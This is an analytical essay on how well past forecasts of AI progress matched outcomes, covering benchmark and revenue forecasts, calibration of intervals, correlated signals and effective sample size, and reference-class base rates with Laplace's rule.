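The combined FrontierMath forecast was very close to the outcome, but it pooled earlier forecasts that were typically too low with later ones that were typically too high. About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30% below the outcome before the announcement and 10% above it afterwards. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's 24% had already passed the earlier median. The two medians were therefore about 11% and 51%.

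A 22-point jump in the score thus went with a jump of about 40 points in the forecast for the end of 2025. Different people answered before and after o3 was announced, so some of the gap could reflect who answered late, but a difference this large surely came mostly from o3. The announcement cut the error by about two-thirds, but it also made people overshoot. If everyone had answered after it, the survey's FrontierMath forecast would have missed by 10 points instead of being accurate to within one.

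Epoch AI thinks the forecasts were too high because forecasters, including its own analyst, reacted slightly too strongly to o3. Some of the error probably came from the measurement. The 24% came from OpenAI's tests, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. The later respondents expected a gain of about 27 points over the year. Adding that gain to 18.7% would have given a forecast of about 45%, roughly halving the error.

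Three other questions had a similar problem with their starting figures. For SWE-bench Verified, the figure was OpenAI's 72% for o3, which allowed five attempts at each task. The question counted only first attempts, and the best eligible score that December was 62%. For Cybench, the survey's organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The $4.7 billion for revenue used OpenAI's figure from August, but by the end of December OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The next table applies the growth that respondents expected to the better starting figures, using points for the benchmarks and a multiple for revenue.

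| Question | Median forecast | Better starting figure | Forecast from that start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, after o3 | About 51% | 18.7% | About 45% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 62% | 78% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 45% | 72% | 82% |
| Revenue | $16 billion | $6.4 billion | $22 billion | $30.4 billion |

All four forecasts move closer to the outcome. The SWE-bench row is approximate because some respondents had seen only the older 55% score, and four rows chosen with hindsight can't establish a rule. But they suggest that a good part of what looks like misjudged progress was a mistake about how well AI systems already performed. Before extending a trend, a forecaster should check that the latest score comes from the same test, under the same conditions, as the score that will decide the question.

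Even with better starting figures, the forecasts would have been 10 points too low for Cybench and $8 billion too low for revenue. Some respondents ignored the trend on Cybench, and many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might attract scrutiny. Many expected revenue to double or triple each year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

Some outcomes were also measured on different tasks from those people had made forecasts about. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, after the forecasts were made, and the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven original tasks.

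The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised the first two ratings. It rewrote its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues expected the third question to go unresolved. Epoch AI nevertheless counted it as Yes, because a later model seemed to meet the old description of a higher rating. The Brier score for all three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but it falls to 0.14 if the third is excluded.

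### AI 2027 and the forecasts of 2025

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, checks the scenario's first few months. For each numerical prediction, it estimates how fast reality moved compared with the scenario, where 100% means exactly on schedule. The overall estimate was about 65%.

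That figure depends on how they combined 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. Averaging within subjects and then across them gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was around $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

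The prediction for how much AI would speed up AI research scored especially badly. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team now thought AI had been less useful at the start than they had assumed. Progress on coding time horizons was at 104% of the pace in the authors' model but 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

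By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. Part of that increase came from the authors no longer grading the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The update also names public interest in AI as their biggest error, although they suspect the survey they chose measured it poorly.

Most other people expected slower progress than *AI 2027* did, and they erred by predicting too little rather than too much. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, Todd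 predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Results for three other formal forecasts, on time horizons, workplace use and revenue, were still within Todd's intervals.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd had assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points, but low scores tend to grow exponentially. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, it will reach 10% after another eighteen months if it keeps gaining two points every six months, but 32% if it keeps doubling.

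AI's progress in mathematics was the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. The solution also came about four decades earlier than the 2016 survey's forecast for top theorems.

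Even recent forecasts have quickly gone out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel estimated the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

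Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that experts had done better, and that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. The review is biased toward finding underestimates because it came out in October 2026 and many of the forecasts were for the end of that year. A forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't be shown to be too high until its deadline. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue, for example, may yet prove too high. The forecasts that AI had already passed, some by a wide margin, were still too low.

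### Whether people overestimate real-world effects

Open Philanthropy's results fit a common view that AI does better on tests, and has less effect on the world, than people expect. The later exercises support only part of this view.

| Forecasters | Number scored | Time ahead | Benchmarks and tasks | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | 32 | 5.5 years | Too low for writing and coding, too high for games and robotics | None |
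| Metaculus community | 69 | From 6 months | Too low | Too high for computing power and papers |
| Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | 38, not all on AI | Up to 3 years | Too low | Too high for climate technology |
| AI 2025 respondents | 10 | About 1 year | Two too low, one too high, two close | Too low for revenue, too high for public concern |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | 15 | Up to 9 months | Too high for SWE-bench Verified | Slightly too low for revenue, too high for valuation and AI's help with research |
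| Todd, August 2025 | 5 | Up to 16 months | Two too low | Within the intervals so far |

The first half of the common view holds up fairly well. The main exception is SWE-bench Verified, where the AI 2025 respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated scores. Both started from 72%, a figure that came from giving o3 several attempts, so their errors are weaker evidence against the view than two separate errors would be.

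Forecasts of AI revenue have been much too low. The AI 2025 respondents expected about half the actual figure, although they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. Superforecasters later predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion that July. Even *AI 2027* projected annual revenue of only $38 billion for the largest company by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Most forecasters also underestimated AI use at work, expecting AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

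Forecasts may be better divided into those about what AI developers and their customers do and those about what depends on everyone else. People have tended to underestimate what developers and customers would do, and to overestimate public concern and investors' valuations. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economy-wide output or employment by now.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes about ten predictions for the year ahead, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. An analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, which counted partial hits as half, scored them at 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 38% on geopolitics and on investment. The predictions were often right about the direction of events but expected them too soon. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Asian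 chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, and this had happened by 2022. The scores for geopolitics and investment are based on only four predictions each, so either would have risen from 38% to 63% if one miss had been a hit.

The record of past forecasts is a reason to raise estimates for benchmarks, especially where scores are still low, but not a reason to lower estimates of revenue or use simply because those are real-world effects.

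### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasts can be unbiased and still overconfident. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the computer scientist Carlini (2025) found a way to detect overconfidence before any question resolved. Carlini had asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, requesting a 90% interval for each answer, which is a range that should contain the truth nine times out of ten.

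If two people's ranges do not overlap, at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose five people are 90% confident that a score will fall between 50% and 70%, and five others are 90% confident that it will fall between 80% and 95%. At most half of them can be right, so the group is overconfident. The same was true of Carlini's readers when they forecast how AI would rank in programming contests, because no possible result fell inside more than half of their ranges. Carlini found overconfidence on all the other questions too.

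The method shows that a group is overconfident but not which members are. It also cannot detect an error the whole group shares, because the members' ranges could all overlap and still be wrong.

The AI 2025 respondents did much better. They could give 80% intervals, and about 77% of their 906 intervals on the seven numerical questions contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. The share ranged from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. But the overall share depends on only seven outcomes. If revenue had grown as slowly as most respondents expected, nearly all their revenue intervals might have contained the outcome, and the group would have looked too cautious.

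### How little a short record proves

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 20 independent milestones, and four of them happen. That is twice as many as expected. The chance that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see at least four is:

1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)] = 1 − (0.122 + 0.270 + 0.285 + 0.190) ≈ 0.13

Here P(k) is the probability that exactly k of the 20 milestones happen. A calibrated forecaster would do this badly about 13% of the time, so the record is only weak evidence of bias. The next table shows how that chance falls as the record includes more milestones, assuming they always happen at twice the forecast rate.

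| Forecasts of 10% | Milestones that happened | Chance of at least this many for a calibrated forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 41% |
| 10 | 2 | 26% |
| 20 | 4 | 13% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2% |

A likelihood ratio shows how much the 20 forecasts should change someone's mind. The chance of exactly four milestones happening is 9% if the true rate is 10%, and 22% if it is 20%. The ratio is 2.4, so a reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one about a 71% chance. It would take roughly 80 independent forecasts at 10% to be fairly sure of detecting a forecaster whose 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time, with only a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a calibrated one.

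None of the exercises above has nearly that many forecasts at a single probability. Levermore had 20 tasks with forecasts between 10% and 49%. About four successes would have matched those forecasts, and there were six, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Individual forecasters' records are usually shorter still. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives ten predictions for the year, five at about 80% and five at about 20%, which its writer checked in August. A calibrated forecaster would get all five of the 80% predictions right 33% of the time, while one so cautious that their 80% predictions always came true would do so every time. Getting all five right would therefore favour excessive caution over calibration by a likelihood ratio of only 3, even in this extreme case.

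The State of AI Report has a longer record, with 69 predictions, of which 48% were full hits. If the predictions were independent, that rate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. But the report did not give probabilities for them, so nobody can tell how 48% compares with the rate the forecasters expected.

The 2022 tournament looks like much stronger evidence than any of these, although it rests on four AI outcomes. Superforecasters gave those outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These figures are taken here as the chances each group gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would have an average as low as the superforecasters' or lower about once in 1,000 times, and as low as the experts' or lower about once in 25. If one improvement in language models drove all four, the chances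 would be closer to one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts.

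## Signals that share a cause

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament missed on four AI benchmarks, and their record looks far worse if those misses were separate mistakes than if they came from a single mistake. Early signals can also share a cause. A new model may set records on ten benchmarks in a day, and ten commentators may then move their forecasts earlier, all because one company improved its training methods. A forecaster who multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each of these twenty signals counts that improvement twenty times.

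### The effective number of signals

The effective number of signals is the number of independent signals that would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. Suppose n signals are noisy readings of the same quantity, such as how close AI is to a milestone. They are equally accurate, each having an error with variance σ². The errors of any two signals have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The sum of the n errors has a variance made up of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Averaging the readings divides that total by n²:

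variance of the average error = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent readings would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten signals with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

| Correlation between errors | 2 signals | 5 signals | 10 signals | 100 signals | Upper limit |
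|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The upper limit, 1/ρ, exists because each signal's error has a part shared by all the signals and a part of its own. Adding signals averages out the separate parts but not the shared one.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) applied similar reasoning to information sources in general and found that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low".

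If the errors follow a bell curve, the effective number of signals can also be used to correct the likelihood ratios. The logarithm of the combined ratio is the average logarithm of the separate ratios multiplied by this effective number. Ten signals that each have a ratio of 1.5 would combine to 1.5^10, or about 58, if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.6, they combine to 1.5^1.56, or about 1.9. A forecaster who starts at 30% should therefore move to 45%, whereas naive multiplication gives 96%. One signal alone would raise the forecast to 39%.

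Real signals are rarely all equally correlated. Suppose nine of the ten are copies of one another and the tenth is independent. Their average correlation is 0.8, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.2. That is correct if the forecaster weights all ten equally. A forecaster who spots the copies can instead combine them into one signal, give it the same weight as the tenth, and have two independent signals. The assumption of bell-curve errors can also fail, for example if a leaked set of test questions occasionally makes every signal badly wrong at once.

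The correlation in the formula is between the signals' errors. Two accurate signals will usually agree because both reflect the truth, and that agreement is no reason to discount them. A forecaster can roughly estimate the correlation by asking how likely the second signal is to mislead if the first one does.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Part of the correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at nearly everything.

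Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far a single number for each model could account for its scores. They gave each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty, and fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The equation explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and an average of 71% on those with more than 25.

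Other researchers have used principal component analysis or related methods, which find the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Their estimates of how much variation a single general factor explains differ widely. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) at 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) at 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the difference. Krakauer's five cover knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, while Epoch AI's also include video, games and operating a computer.

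The factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a trend, but it is still a reason not to assume that correlations measured on old models apply to new ones.

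These are correlations between scores, so they can't be used directly in the formula for the effective number. The forecaster also has to consider how the shared factor relates to the milestone. Suppose the milestone is AI taking over the work of AI researchers. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench, a test of this ability, has tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code. A model that has become better at tidy tasks in general could set records on ten such tests and still be poor at messy work. The ten records would then share one large error, and an eleventh would add little information. But if the milestone is a high score on another tidy test, the shared factor is what the forecaster wants to measure.

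Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The second-largest factor in the data is weak evidence for the contingent world. It separates models that are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models dominate the first group. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the gains apparently did not carry over fully to mathematics.

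The two worlds produce similar benchmark scores today but call for different forecasts. In the deep world, record mathematics scores are a good signal of progress in a neglected field such as bookkeeping, but in the contingent world this is true only if developers are also investing in bookkeeping. Someone forecasting a milestone in a field that AI companies have ignored should therefore give general progress less weight than the correlations suggest.

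### One programme behind many measurements

Signals can also share a source. In Costa's audit of public evidence through August 12, 2026, METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative measurements, and 15 other sources produced the rest. Costa measures this concentration by squaring each source's share and adding the squares. The total is 0.542, and METR's squared share is 0.536 of it. Dividing 1 by 0.542 gives 1.85, so the record is as concentrated as one with 1.85 equally large sources.

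This calculation measures how evenly the record is divided among sources. It doesn't estimate how closely their errors are related, so it differs from the effective number of signals. The true effective number would be lower than 1.85 if two separate programmes test the same models on similar tasks, and higher if METR's measurements differ in their errors.

The 52 measurements also overlap. The audit includes METR's horizons at both 50% and 80% reliability for 26 systems, which would account for all 52. Each system's two horizons summarise its performance on the same kind of tasks in different ways. Costa adds that shared tasks, procedures and statistical choices can give all the results similar errors, and that too few programmes overlap to estimate METR's particular bias.

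The audit probably exaggerates how much the whole field depends on METR. Costa describes the record as a sample, not a census, and chose systems partly to try to relate training compute to METR's results. A sample chosen for that purpose is likely to contain many METR measurements.

A single programme is good for comparing models and tracking trends, as long as the test stays the same, but poor for establishing how capable the models are in absolute terms. If METR's tasks made every model's time horizon look twice as long as it really is, averaging 52 measurements would not remove the error, and a forecast of when AI will complete month-long tasks would be too early. The estimated growth rate would still be correct, because the doubling cancels when one horizon is divided by another. In general, if two readings each have error variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the difference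 between the readings has error variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). This shrinks as the correlation rises, and at a correlation of 0.6 it is 60% smaller than for independent readings.

### Forecasters who share information

When many people agree on a forecast, their agreement may come from reading the same reports, which would make it weaker evidence. In the AI 2025 survey, the organisers gave all 421 respondents the same outdated figure for AI companies' revenue. Averaging more responses could not remove an error that came from the question itself, although that error explains only part of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue.

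*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes a way to reduce this kind of error. People give their own estimate and also guess the average of everyone else's. Guesses about other people tend to rely on what everybody knows, so comparing the two answers helps to separate shared information from private information. The method can then give the private information more weight than a simple average would.

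Forecasts of COVID-19 show how large the loss from shared errors can be. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had an error 34% lower than a simple baseline, while the median model in it had an error 13% lower. The paper calculates that combining 28 unbiased models with unrelated errors would have lowered the error by 97%. That figure looks too high, because the average absolute error falls with the square root of the number of independent forecasts, which would make the improvement about 84%, still far more than 34%. If the models were unbiased and equally good, combining about 1.7 independent models would be enough to reduce the relative error from 0.87 to 0.66. Twenty-eight models would give the same reduction if their errors had a correlation of about 0.56.

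People who forecast on Metaculus seem to be more independent. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* found little evidence of herding, in which forecasters copy the existing median. It also found that accuracy improves slowly after the first ten forecasters. The formula predicts such slow improvement even without herding. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 forecasters to 30 raises the effective number only from 2.7 to 3.1. The study covered questions on all subjects, so forecasts about AI could be more or less correlated.

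AI forecasters make more similar errors than human forecasters do, even when the models are not copying a market price. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

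Some of that 0.77 correlation is unavoidable. If an event with a 20% chance happens, everyone who correctly said 20% has the same error of 80 percentage points. Judging by the published Brier scores, the correlation would have been roughly 0.5 if each model's forecast had been the Metaculus community's forecast plus unrelated noise. The models' errors were therefore more correlated than chance events can explain, but the comparison with 0.1 to 0.3 is misleading unless researchers measured the human errors in the same way.

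Spiro also looked for signs that AI models had influenced human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the community's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but no more than they would have if they had just moved towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so this result is weak evidence that people remained independent of the models. Little can be inferred from it about late 2026, when far more forecasters use AI.

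Using models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among models from Google alone. One trio from three companies had a correlation of 0.56, which made it equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between leading models and smaller open models was only 0.07, but the smaller models were less accurate, and adding them did not improve on the best trio's majority vote.

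*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest AI teams combined models that were accurate and made different errors, based on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. A weak forecaster with unusual opinions can add information, but only if the opinions are unusual because they rest on different evidence.

### When one advance settles several questions

Outcomes can share a cause as well. Between September and November 2026, AI settled several problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On October 6, it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power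 to computers with very little memory, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

Someone forecasting these questions separately would have seen several resolve within three months, largely for the same reasons. AI models had become much better at research mathematics, and companies had decided to devote a lot of computing power to famous problems. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours.

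Logic can link questions too. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as solving the problems exactly. A platform could have posted a separate question about each problem, and a single proof of the conjecture would have settled them all.

Suppose a cautious forecaster gave each of four problems a 5% chance of being solved by the end of 2026, an optimistic forecaster gave each a 30% chance, and AI solved all four. The optimist gave each outcome six times the probability. If the outcomes were independent, the likelihood ratio in the optimist's favour would be 6 × 6 × 6 × 6, or 1,296. If all four depended on a single advance, so that AI would solve either all of them or none, the ratio would be 6. A reader who began with no preference between the forecasters should be 99.9% confident that the optimist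 had the better view in the first case, and 86% confident in the second.

The real cluster lies between these extremes. The advance did not settle everything, since P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture, two other famous problems, were still open in late November. But someone who had dismissed the chance of a Navier–Stokes solution in August, as most AI researchers surveyed in 2024 would have done, would probably have dismissed the others on the same grounds.

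Forecasts made at different times can provide additional tests. By October, forecasters knew that AI had solved Navier–Stokes, so a new forecast about the Riemann hypothesis tested how well they had learned from that result. The probability of several outcomes can be written as a chain:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

A forecaster who states conditional probabilities in advance can earn credit at each step. Someone could reasonably have given AI a 5% chance of solving each of Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, but a 40% chance of solving the Riemann hypothesis if it solved Navier–Stokes first. The two 5% forecasts alone would not show that judgement, which turned out to be a good one.

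Correlation between outcomes makes an average Brier score depend more on luck, though it does not bias the score. The effective-number formula applies here too, using the correlation between outcomes. If a calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 independent milestones, the share that happens will have a standard error of 3 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes, the 100 forecasts count as about nine independent ones, and the standard error is about 10 points. The forecaster could easily see 20 milestones happen instead of ten without making any mistake.

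Correlated outcomes worsen the shortage of evidence about forecasters. Reliably detecting someone whose 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time takes about 80 independent questions. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, even thousands of similar questions provide no more information than ten independent ones. Only questions with different causes, or from different periods, can add enough information.

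Scores on the five benchmarks in the AI 2025 survey are correlated, so the accuracy of the five forecasts is less impressive than five separate successes would be. One remedy is to average the results within each group of related questions before averaging across the groups, as the AI Futures Project did in one of its estimates for *AI 2027*. This keeps a single advance from dominating the score, but someone has to decide which questions belong together, preferably before the outcomes are known.

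### What correlation makes predictable

When signals share a cause, they are redundant, but a forecaster can also use one of them to predict several outcomes. If benchmark scores were unrelated, a record in mathematics would not help predict coding scores, and a forecaster would need separate evidence for every milestone.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) tested how well a few of a model's benchmark scores predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but scores were available for only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. In the parts of the data with no gaps, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. They then hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and other models' results. The median error was 4.6 percentage points.

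The researchers also identified five benchmarks that would predict a model's other scores to within 3.93 points, including tests of graduate-level science, competitive programming and abstract puzzles. That figure understates the error, because they chose the five benchmarks using the same data on which they measured the error, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error.

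In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models in order of release and predicted each one's scores using only data from earlier models and a few of its own scores, chosen at random. The typical error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures count the known scores as perfect predictions, so they understate the error, especially when more scores are known. Even so, most of a new model's results were predictable soon after its first few scores appeared.

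This is useful for forecasting whether a model will pass a threshold on a particular benchmark. If the method predicts 80% and the threshold is 60%, the model will very probably pass. If the threshold is 82%, the prediction is little help, because half of all errors are larger than the median error.

Several correlated signals can also be better than one. Ho and colleagues combined benchmark scores into a single capability number and used it to predict METR's time horizons. It explained 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. The extra scores helped because combining benchmarks averages out the peculiarities of each, but they helped much less than the same number of independent signals would have. A combined index can still count some evidence twice. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two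 similar halves would roughly double its weight in their index without adding information.

The predictions are least accurate where developers have specialised. The scores predicted from the single capability number were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high for several Claude models on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Forecasters of coding milestones should therefore look at coding results from developers who concentrate on coding, even when a general index is available.

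A change in how developers build models can break the trends on many benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues calculate that extending the trend in capability from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities, probably because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. Forecasters who had applied that trend to twenty benchmarks would have tended to underestimate progress on all of them.

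## Forecasts with few comparable events

When past events share causes, forecasters have fewer independent events to learn from, and they still have to decide which ones resemble the milestone. The past events a forecaster treats as comparable are called a reference class. Most milestones fit several reasonable classes with different base rates, which statisticians call the reference-class problem.

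### Three classes for one milestone

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company said it had met its earlier goal of building an automated "research intern". Such a system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A forecaster could compare the 2028 goal with at least three sets of past events.

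| Reference class | Came true on time | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' dated forecasts for their own AI systems | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Yearly predictions in the State of AI Report | 33 of 69 | 48% |
| OpenAI's dated goals for automating research | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The six company forecasts are General Motors' for robotaxis in 2019, Musk's for 2020 and 2025, Tesla's for the first half of 2026, Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code, and OpenAI's for the research intern. These are well-known forecasts, not a complete list, and the success rate changes with small choices about which to include and how to score them. Excluding the four car forecasts leaves one success in two, or 50%. Keeping all six but counting Amodei's as correct, because some teams at Anthropic reached 90% in time, gives two in six, or 33%.

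All three classes are defensible. Companies have reasons to sound optimistic, so their past forecasts are a sensible check on OpenAI's. The State of AI Report offers many more cases, but outsiders made those predictions, they looked only a year ahead, and some were about politics or investment. OpenAI's own goals are the closest match, but only one has reached its deadline, that goal was easier than the next, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had been met. Narrowing a class usually makes its members more relevant but its base rate less reliable.

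### Laplace's rule of succession

One success in one attempt does not justify a forecast of 100%. Laplace's rule of succession gives a more cautious estimate. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from a uniform prior, the same assumption that gave an average success rate of 17/22 for 16 passes in 20 tasks. It changes the three base rates above to 25%, 48% and 67%. The rate for the largest class hardly changes, because its 69 predictions outweigh the two imaginary ones that the rule adds.

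If the event has never happened, s is 0 and the answer depends entirely on n, the number of years without success. Nobody has fully automated AI research, for example, but a forecaster could start counting those years from any of several dates. The chance of at least one success in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1).

| Start of the count | Years without success | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next five years |
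|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, when AI became a research field | 70 | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared | 4 | 17% | 50% |

The forecast for next year varies twelvefold, although every row describes the same lack of success. The rule also assumes that the chance is the same every year, which makes little sense when investment is growing quickly. A forecaster could count research effort instead of years. If effort doubles every year, the coming year will contain about as much as all earlier years combined, and the rule gives a chance of about 50%. Laplace's rule therefore guards against forecasts of 0% or 100%, but the forecaster still has to decide what to count.

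One reader commenting on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* applied the rule to METR's time horizons. The horizons had followed an exponential curve for six years, so the rule gave a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of a break in the trend in the next two years. The reader assumed that half of all breaks would be upward, which left an 11% chance of a sudden acceleration. But someone who thinks the trend already broke once, when reasoning models appeared in 2024, would count one break in six years instead of none, which doubles the estimated chance of a break in any one year from 1/8 to 2/8.

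### Borrowing from loosely similar events

A forecaster does not have to choose a single class. Partial pooling combines a class's own record with the overall rate across several loosely similar classes, and relies more on the overall rate when the class is small. A simple version is:

pooled estimate = (s + k × overall rate) / (n + k)

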